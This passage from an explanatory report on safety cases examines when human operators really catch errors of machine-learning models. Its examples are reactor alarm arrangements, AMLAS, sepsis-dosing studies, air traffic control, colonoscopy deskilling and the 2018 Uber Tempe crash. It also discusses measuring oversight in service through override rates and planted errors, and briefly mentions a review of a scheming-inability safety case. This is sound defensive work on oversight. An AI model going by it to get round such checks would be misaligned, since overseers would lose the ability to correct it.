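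Claim 4 depends on more than written authority. Gaube and colleagues also list skill, willingness and the drawbacks of intervening, and they warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting a model's output quickly. If stopping the reactor means losing a $300,000 batch and arguing with a manager, operators have a strong reason not to use their authority to stop it. An assessor should find out how managers treated the last few operators who stopped a batch for a false alarm.

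The evidence for claim 5 comes from testing the plant's own operators on errors the model makes. Claim 6 requires a search for causes that could disable several safeguards at once, and that search should include the operator. If operators can bypass the shutdown, a single misjudgement can defeat both the operator's check and the shutdown. For claim 7, the owner needs to drill operators in running the plant without the model, since people who have followed its proposals for a year may be out of practice at choosing set-points.

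Claims 3 to 5 matter only where the owner takes operator credit. They may hold for one kind of error and fail for another, so the owner should argue them separately for misses, false alarms and wrong recommendations.

### The argument for reactor arrangement C

In arrangement C, the model raises an alarm and an independent shutdown system backs up the operator. The owner's main claim is that the reactor will have no more than one accident in 10,000 years. With a shutdown system that fails on 0.5% of demands, the owner can meet this target only by taking credit for the operator's response to the alarm.

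| Claim | Supporting evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Route | The assessor's trace of the output, checked against the installed wiring and software | The model's estimate also adjusts the feed rate, or another program suppresses some alarms |
| 2. Model errors | At most 5% of runaways missed in records the model has not trained on, covering every expected feed and cause | The model misses far more of the runaways that begin with a blocked coolant line |
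| 3. Noticing errors | None for misses, so the operator gets no credit for catching them | The calculation assumes that operators notice some misses |
| 4. Ability to act | Timed drills, and a written instruction to stop the reactor at every alarm | Operators telephone a supervisor first, or the response takes longer than the runaway allows |
| 5. Catch rate | Drills and an alarm log in which operators fail to act on at most 10% of alarms | Operators wait to see whether the temperature rises |
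| 6. Independence | Separate sensor, power and wiring for the shutdown, and tests of its failure rate | A common cause disables both safeguards, or operators can bypass the shutdown |
| 7. Fallback | A timer that detects the loss of the model, and a rule for what operators do next | Production continues on the shutdown alone with no time limit |

Claim 3 is false for misses, because the operator in C has no other information that would reveal a runaway in time. This does not defeat the whole argument, because the calculation already counts every miss as a failure of the alarm route and relies on the shutdown to deal with it. The owner should state openly that claim 3 fails for misses, because otherwise a later reader may assume that a watchful operator would catch them.

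Operators cannot check for false alarms either, so the argument works only if they stop the reactor every time the alarm sounds. The argument therefore also needs evidence that an abrupt stop is safe.

Claims 2 and 5 share a single allowance. To meet the target, the alarm route may fail on no more than 20% of runaways, whether through the model or the operator. A test with 5 misses in 100 runaways gives an upper limit of 10% on the model's true miss rate. If the miss rate is that high and the operator fails to act on 10% of alarms, the alarm route fails on 19% of runaways. This gives 0.000095 accidents a year, just inside the target of 0.0001. At that miss rate, an assessor would have to reject the argument if operators failed to act on more than about 11% of alarms.

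The fallback is also acceptable only for a limited time. While the model is out of service, the shutdown alone allows 0.0005 accidents a year, five times the target. The reactor could run like this for about 23 days a year, or 6% of the time, before its average accident rate for the year exceeded the target, and only if everything else performed exactly as claimed. A sensible rule would be to bring the current batch to a safe end and start no more until the model is working again.

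Improving the shutdown until it meets the target on its own may well cost less than proving claims 3 to 5, because engineers can test a valve and a temperature switch many times without changing how those parts respond.

### AMLAS and the argument for the model

Claim 2 needs a separate argument because confidence in a test result depends on how engineers chose the data, trained the model and installed it. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed a six-stage method for building such an argument, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS).

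| Stage | What the engineers do | Reactor alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the model must meet | Warn of a runaway in time for the operator to stop it |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable performance and robustness | Detect 95% of runaways ten minutes ahead, even with noisy readings |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Include every feed and every known cause of a runaway |
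| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it during development | Choose an alarm threshold |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data kept apart from development | Count misses in batches the developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test it as part of the system | Check that the alarm reaches the control room in time |

Each stage ends with a template for its part of the argument, which engineers complete with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) counts 34 items of evidence in the whole process. It applies AMLAS to a car's pedestrian emergency braking system, which is on the control route. The stages also repeat, so engineers may return to the data or even the requirements after a failure in verification.

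Stage 3 matters because flaws in the data can distort the measured error rate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came almost entirely from men (93.6%), so its reported accuracy might not hold for women. In another study they cite, a model for eye images made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. The reactor's owner faces a similar problem in deciding which past batches to label as the beginning of a runaway.

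At stage 1 of the method, Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to take account of human oversight, and of problems such as automation bias, when they decide what to require of the model. In arrangement C, if operators fail to act on 10% of alarms, the model can be allowed to miss up to 11% of runaways, but if they fail to act on 15%, it can be allowed to miss only about 6%. An optimistic assumption about how reliably operators respond therefore lowers the standard for the model.

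This advice appears in a note, and notes in AMLAS only clarify its requirements. AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that engineers have correctly decided what the component must do. The safety case for the whole plant has to justify that assumption. A developer could therefore complete all six stages of AMLAS without any evidence that operators catch the model's errors.

### The AI Clinician

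*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. If a doctor must approve each dose, the model is on the approval route, like the one in arrangement D.

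The AI Clinician learned by reinforcement learning from the records of earlier patients, with a reward if the patient survived for 90 days. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) has since adapted it for reinforcement learning. The paper notes that the choice of reward influences which situations a model explores while learning. Decisions in stage 4 can therefore change the data from stage 3. The AI Clinician largely avoids this problem because it learned from a fixed set of records.

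Doctors disagree about the correct dose, so Festor and colleagues could not simply require it. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated, and a single blood pressure target does not suit every patient. The researchers instead used expert opinion and published research to define four clearly dangerous decisions, then counted how often clinicians had made each one when the patient's condition made it possible.

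| Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| The maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| No fluid for a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| The maximum fluid dose for a patient with normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

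The original model recommended three of these decisions significantly less often than clinicians had made them. The difference was not significant for the third decision in the table. The researchers then added a 30-point penalty to the reward for every hazardous decision in the records and retrained the model. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

Clinicians had made one of the four decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points (2.2%). The original model recommended one at 20,079 points, and the retrained model did so at 18,929 (1.9%), which is 12% fewer than the clinicians.

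The 1.9% figure makes the remaining problem look small because most data points came from patients for whom none of the four decisions was possible. At least one of the decisions was possible at no more than 158,028 data points, so the retrained model still recommended a hazardous dose at at least about 12% of them. The figures also come from the training data, whereas the verification stage of AMLAS calls for data the developers have set aside.

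The comparison with clinicians may make the model look better than it is. Some patients were probably near the end of life, and doctors may have deliberately left their low blood pressure untreated. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited treatment, but acknowledge that some probably remained. Other patients may have had a brain haemorrhage that called for unusually high blood pressure.

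Also, a penalty during training discourages hazardous recommendations but does not rule them out. Since all four hazardous decisions are defined numerically, a short conventional program could check each recommendation and withhold any that met one of the definitions. This check would not depend on what the model had learned, though doctors would need a way to override it for unusual patients.

### What was left to the clinician

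Festor and colleagues did not test how clinicians respond to the remaining hazardous recommendations. They also left out field testing and other hazards, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure. They describe their work as necessary but not sufficient.

Several of the same researchers later tested the clinician's role. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and chose doses before seeing a recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe. They then asked whether the physician would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

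The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A safety case can count such a request as stopping the error only if a senior colleague is available in time and recognises the error.

If the physicians fail to stop 17% of unsafe recommendations, they reduce this risk by a factor of about six. The conditions were favourable because the errors were extreme, a third of the recommendations were unsafe and nobody was in a hurry. Eye-tracking of half the physicians showed that they looked at the chart or monitor no more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They may have compared the recommendation with the dose they had already chosen, in which case a physician who sees the recommendation first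 could do worse.

The result is still encouraging for claim 3, because the physicians had information about the patient that did not come from the model. For claim 5, it supports a catch rate of roughly four in five for obvious errors in this procedure. The rate for subtler errors is unknown.

### Specifying what the overseer does

The statement "a clinician reviews every recommendation" omits most of what an assessor needs to know about the review. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for the missing details and fill it in for air traffic control, where AI tools can predict aircraft paths, warn of collisions and recommend new routes.

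| Part of the process | Air traffic control |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Controllers continuously compare the AI's output with other instruments, paper or electronic flight strips, and reports from ground staff |
| Assess | They look for implausible predictions and consider the tool's recent reliability, their own confidence and their workload |
| Decide and intervene | They choose from six options |
| Authority | Controllers and supervisors may override a recommendation at once or disable a faulty system |
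| Record | The system logs every action and voice communication |
| Fallback | A basic backup system provides enough support for every aircraft to land |

The six options are to accept the recommendation, override it, modify it, check it with someone else such as the pilot, switch off part of the AI and work manually, or refer the problem to technical staff. An operator who can only accept or reject has no good response to a recommendation that is partly right or doubtful. A safety case should include the time each option takes, because a controller with two aircraft on converging paths may be unable to wait for a second opinion.

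The template also separates three layers of oversight. Controllers and their supervisors deal with individual outputs as they appear. Engineers and experienced controllers look for patterns over weeks or months and can have the model retrained. Compliance staff check that the organisation follows regulations and can suspend a system. If reports of overrides do not reach the engineers, a controller may override the same bad recommendation many times without anyone correcting the model.

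Gaube and colleagues say the controllers' oversight can fail under heavy workload or when it is unclear whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. Their example is a useful specification for claims 3, 4 and 7. It illustrates the template rather than documenting a particular control centre. It contains no measured catch rate, so it cannot support claim 5.

### Faults that reviewers should look for

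A common fault in safety cases is to offer "the human decides" as evidence. A reviewer can find this fault by tracing each claim about the operator to its supporting documents. If the only documents are a job description and a procedure, they establish who may act, but not what would alert that person to an error. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar objection to a frontier AI developer's safety case that relied on human oversight without specifying how it would work.

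Some owners count one operator as two independent safeguards. Suppose the owner of arrangement C assumes that the operator fails to act on 10% of alarms, then adds "operator watches the temperature trend" as a separate safeguard that also fails 10% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 1%, and the calculated accident rate falls from 0.0000725 to about 0.00003 a year. But the two failures are not independent, because an operator who has left the room can do neither task. To find such duplication, a reviewer can list every human action in the argument with the person who performs it, the information they use and the minutes in which they must act. The list should include any severity or controllability rating that already assumes a human response.

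Assigning a second person to oversee a system does not always add a safeguard, because each person may leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their template to a hiring system in which two people had formal oversight duties.

Training is a weak mitigation when it is the only protection against a hazard. To find such hazards, a reviewer can cross out every training entry in the hazard record and see which hazards have no protection left. Only a test can show whether operators catch more errors after training, because attendance records only confirm that they took the course.

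Average accuracy can hide poor performance on dangerous cases. The reactor's model makes 525,600 checks a year. If a runaway takes ten minutes to develop and happens once in ten years, a model that never raised an alarm would be wrong on about one check a year on average. It would be 99.9998% accurate but miss every runaway. Some errors of the same kind are also more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph.

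In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system's treatment recommendations for 6,928 sepsis patients were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but significantly worse in complex cases. Doctors are most likely to want advice in those cases.

The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas they would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Another group, given less prescriptive advice, chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Physicians can therefore improve on weak advice, and withholding a firm recommendation does not always help them. A reviewer cannot predict from the model's accuracy alone how the person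 and the model will perform together, and should ask how many dangerous cases the test included and what the results were on those cases, with and without the person.

### Whether naming an operator only shifts the blame

If a safety case names the operator as a safeguard, people may blame the operator after an accident. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They also argue that oversight works only if an organisation assigns it to someone and trains them, so leaving the operator out of the safety case would not solve the problem.

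In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when a support system limits their choices. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI disabled the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations, but every action in the tenth led to a crash. The participants then rated how responsible they felt.

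Participants with only one available action made more accurate decisions than the others, but felt less responsible for the crash. They also felt they knew less and had less influence on the outcome. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions. According to the paper's summary, views of the AI's responsibility did not change, although the results include a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six.

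When the support system left participants only one action, the improvement came from the system. That action was always correct in the first nine situations, so participants could only match the system or do worse by rejecting it. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight is worth requiring in such a design. If the system had made mistakes, participants could have rejected the action but not replaced it with a better one.

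The experiment measured how responsible participants felt, which may differ from how a court or an employer would judge them. No real drone was at risk, and participants did not need flying experience. Their reaction still fits a common philosophical account that Faas and colleagues describe, in which a person is responsible for a harm only if they contributed to it and understood the situation well enough.

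Those conditions closely resemble claims 3 and 4. An operator who can recognise an error and has the time and authority to stop it is a safeguard, and it is fair to expect them to act. If either claim is false, naming the operator as a safeguard does not reduce the risk, but it lets investigators blame them for an accident. An assessor can check by recalculating the accident rate without the operator. If the rate does not rise, the operator is not a safeguard against that hazard.

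In arrangement C, operators can fairly be responsible for responding to alarms, provided managers accept that some stops will be for false alarms. Operators cannot be responsible for misses, so the safety case should instead name the people who accepted the model's 5% miss rate and the shutdown's 0.5% failure rate, since they had the information and the authority to demand something better.

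## Checking in service that advice has not become control

A safety case describes a plant at the time of acceptance. Over the following years, the operator's approval may gradually stop protecting the reactor, even if the model in arrangement D keeps the same software, error rate and on-screen buttons.

Approval protects the reactor only if operators accept dangerous set-points less often than sound ones. If they accept both equally often, the model is in practice controlling the feed. Asking whether the equipment would act without the operator doesn't detect this shift from advice to control, because someone still has to press the button.

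### How approval loses its effect

Operators may stop opening the trend screen to check proposals after hundreds in a row have been sound. The owner may cut staffing, for example by merging four control rooms and leaving one operator to approve set-points for four reactors. Operators can lose a second source of information if an independent temperature gauge fails and nobody replaces it because the model's display already includes a temperature. Managers can make acceptance the default by requiring a written reason only for refusals. Operators also have less time for each decision if production moves to shorter batches with more set-point changes per hour.

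These changes can alter the model's classification even though none of them modifies the software and the people who make them may never have read the safety case. With several independent safeguards, D could qualify for index 2 under MIL-STD-882E because the operator had to complete the model's command. If operators approve everything, the model in effect controls the equipment, and its index becomes 1. Both of the dangerous proposals it makes each year then reach the reactor.

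### What the override rate proves

Most systems already record how often operators reject or change an output. If the owner also knows how often the model is wrong, this override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors that operators catch.

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and operators override 1%. In 1,000 outputs there are 20 errors and 10 overrides. Even if every override is correct, operators have accepted 10 of the 20 errors. In general,

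$$\text{share of wrong outputs accepted} = 1 - \frac{c\,r}{e} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{r}{e}$$

where $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $r$ is the override rate and $c$ is the share of overrides that are correct. If only half the overrides are correct, operators have accepted 15 of the 20 errors, or 75%.

A low override rate alone does not show that operators are catching the model's errors. Operators who override 1% of outputs may be catching every error of a model that is wrong 1% of the time, or at most a tenth of the errors of a model that is wrong 10% of the time. A fall in the rate is just as ambiguous, since the model may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking its outputs.

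The bound is also useless when errors are rarer than overrides. In arrangement D, 1 proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, or about 2 of the 2,000 made each year. If operators override 1% of proposals, they reject 20 a year, and all 20 could be sound.

To find out how many errors get through, someone has to examine the outputs that operators accepted. The reactor's engineers could replay each accepted set-point in a simulator, using readings from a sensor that the model doesn't use. A plant with too many outputs for this could check a random sample. If a random sample of 300 accepted outputs contains no errors, the error rate among all accepted outputs is below 1% with 95% confidence. That limit is good enough for a model whose errors are common and mild, but far too coarse for dangerous set-points that occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

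### Measuring the checks themselves

| Measure | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Well below the model's known error rate | Overrides of sound outputs |
| Time to decision | Approvals too fast to include a check | Slow approvals without a check |
| Response to planted errors | Operators accept more of them | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Alarms per operator per shift | A rising count | Runaways for which no alarm sounds |
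| Unaided performance | Worse than before the model arrived | Whether operators check while the model is running |

Time to decision is easy to record. If an operator needs at least 20 seconds to open the trend screen and read the independent sensor, an approval after 4 seconds did not include that check, unless the operator had looked just beforehand. A long delay is weak evidence of a check, because the operator may have been on the telephone. Operators who know that managers watch decision times can also wait before they click.

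Engineers can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. In arrangement D, they could insert a dangerous set-point that the control system will refuse to carry out, and tell the operator straight afterwards. If each of the plant's 12 operators receives one a month, the owner gets 36 results a quarter. With a true catch rate of 95%, operators would miss five or more in only about 3% of quarters. If the rate fell to 75%, they would miss that many in about 97% of quarters. Five misses in a quarter is therefore a reasonable limit at which to suspend operator credit. The limit also works if a few people cause the whole decline, because three operators who accept everything would miss nine.

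The plant would then have 144 planted errors a year and only two real ones. Frequent planted errors may keep operators alert, so the measured catch rate applies only as long as the planting continues. Operators may also start to assume that any strange proposal is a test. The written response must be the same for planted and real errors, and the owner should never excuse a missed error because the operator guessed it was planted.

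The owner should count alarms per operator as well as per reactor. The model in arrangement B gives about one false alarm a week, so an operator who covers four such reactors gets about four a week, although none of the models has changed. The assumption that operators fail to act on only 10% of alarms came from a control room with fewer alarms, so it may not hold for this operator.

### Loss of unaided skill

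An operator who has followed a model for a year may also become worse at the task itself. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A learned model can mark suspicious areas on the endoscopist's screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a model in late 2021. As part of a trial, the model then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study retrospectively compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the model arrived and the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the model arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

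Before the model was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate in 648 examinations without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Inexperience does not explain the fall, because all 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the association remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, although these were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial fall.

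The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI or avoid it, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points to workload, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later figure excludes the first 100 at each centre, so the real increase was probably larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations.

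The examinations with AI give some support to these objections. Their detection rate was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. If the model helped at all, this rate should have been higher than the rate before the model was introduced, but it was lower. A change in patients or workload could have reduced detection both with and without AI, in which case loss of skill accounts for only part of the six-point drop.

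A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
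|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group performed about as well after the AI period as before it. The small fall in the experienced group was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial does not rule out an effect almost as large as the Polish one. Some inexperienced endoscopists did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

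The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though the doctors may have improved with practice over that time.

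An operator in arrangement D who must take over when the model fails is in much the same position as the Polish doctors, because the model was running the day before. Skill that returns after some months would not help with a sudden failure. The Polish result is therefore more relevant to the plant's fallback, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that people who use a reliable tool may move their attention to other parts of the job. They do not regard this as harmful in itself, provided the institution preserves the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. In a reply published with the letter, the study's researchers describe their own work as hypothesis-generating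 and call for rigorous trials.

The reactor's owner does not need to wait for those trials. Operators could choose set-points without the model in one simulator session a month, and the owner could compare the results with a baseline measured before installation.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber relied on the car's operator to pay attention but rarely checked whether she did. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's perception system did.

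| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
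| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the system holds back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The system detected the woman early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

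When the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to confirm the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

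The model was on the control route because it steered and braked without anyone's approval. But in an emergency, Uber relied mainly on the operator. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, recognise the danger herself and take over. For her, the missing alert had the same effect as a miss in arrangement B, except that she could have seen the woman through the windscreen. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding.

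The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber had also removed two other safeguards. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with collision warning and automatic braking. These switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

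The other safeguard was a second person in the car. About five months before the crash, Uber removed that person so that it could run more cars, and gave the task of recording unusual events to the operator in the driver's seat. She then had more to do and no colleague to notice if she stopped watching the road.

The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It had already found inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of cars with driver assistance, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

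### What Uber's records could have shown

Uber already had the data it needed to notice the problem, because a camera in the car filmed the operator. During the 31.5 minutes when the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

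A supervisor could have checked a few still images instead of watching the whole recording. The operator looked down 34% of the time, so ten images from random, well-separated moments would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one downward look, and would have included three or four on average. One such image means little, because operators also had to use a tablet, but several would have justified watching more of the recording.

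Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. Because the company usually checked a recording only after someone reported a possible violation, it could not estimate from these cases how common violations were, as it could have from random checks.

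The operator's other records looked good. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had received a performance award. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She would have scored highly on a test of how quickly she responded to alerts, even though she was not watching for dangers that triggered no alert. The owner of arrangement B could likewise mistake quick responses to alarms for evidence that operators will notice a miss.

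When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. It kept Volvo's braking active and removed the one-second delay. If the operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

### When to reopen the classification

Regular measurements show gradual changes, but some events should trigger a new assessment immediately. The owner can list these events in advance and name the person who must report each one.

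| Event | What to reassess | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Error rate, types of error and the operators' catch rate | The supplier, before installation |
| New operators start, or the plant uses a new feed | Catch rate, or the model's conditions of use | The shift manager |
| Staffing falls, or operators take on more reactors or duties | Time available and alarms per operator | The production manager |
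| Another safeguard or a source of information is lost | Accident rate without it | The maintenance manager |
| A procedure makes refusing harder than accepting | Whether the approval still counts as a check | Whoever changes the procedure |
| A service measure crosses its limit | Operator credit | The engineer who monitors it |

A model update needs a new assessment even if it makes the model better. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Suppose an update to the model in arrangement D halves the number of dangerous proposals, from two a year to one. At high dependence, operators were letting through 1.05 a year. If they now trust the model enough to accept every proposal, they will let through 1.0 a year, almost as many as before. An update can also move the errors to situations where operators have learnt to trust the model.

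A model can affect new users differently from the people they replace. In the Norwegian trial, the model helped inexperienced endoscopists find more polyps but had no significant effect on experienced ones. A catch rate measured in one group of operators is therefore weak evidence of the catch rate among their replacements.

The loss of another safeguard is the most urgent event. If maintenance staff take the independent shutdown in arrangement C out of service, the reactor is effectively in arrangement B until they restore the shutdown, and its accident rate is 200 times higher during that time.

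The people who report these events should not decide alone whether the plant may keep running. At Uber, the head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, so one person was responsible for both running the test cars and judging their risks. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department. The reactor's owner should name one safety engineer who does not report to production and who has the authority to withdraw operator credit immediately. Until a new assessment is complete, the plant should run only if its remaining safeguards meet the target without that credit.
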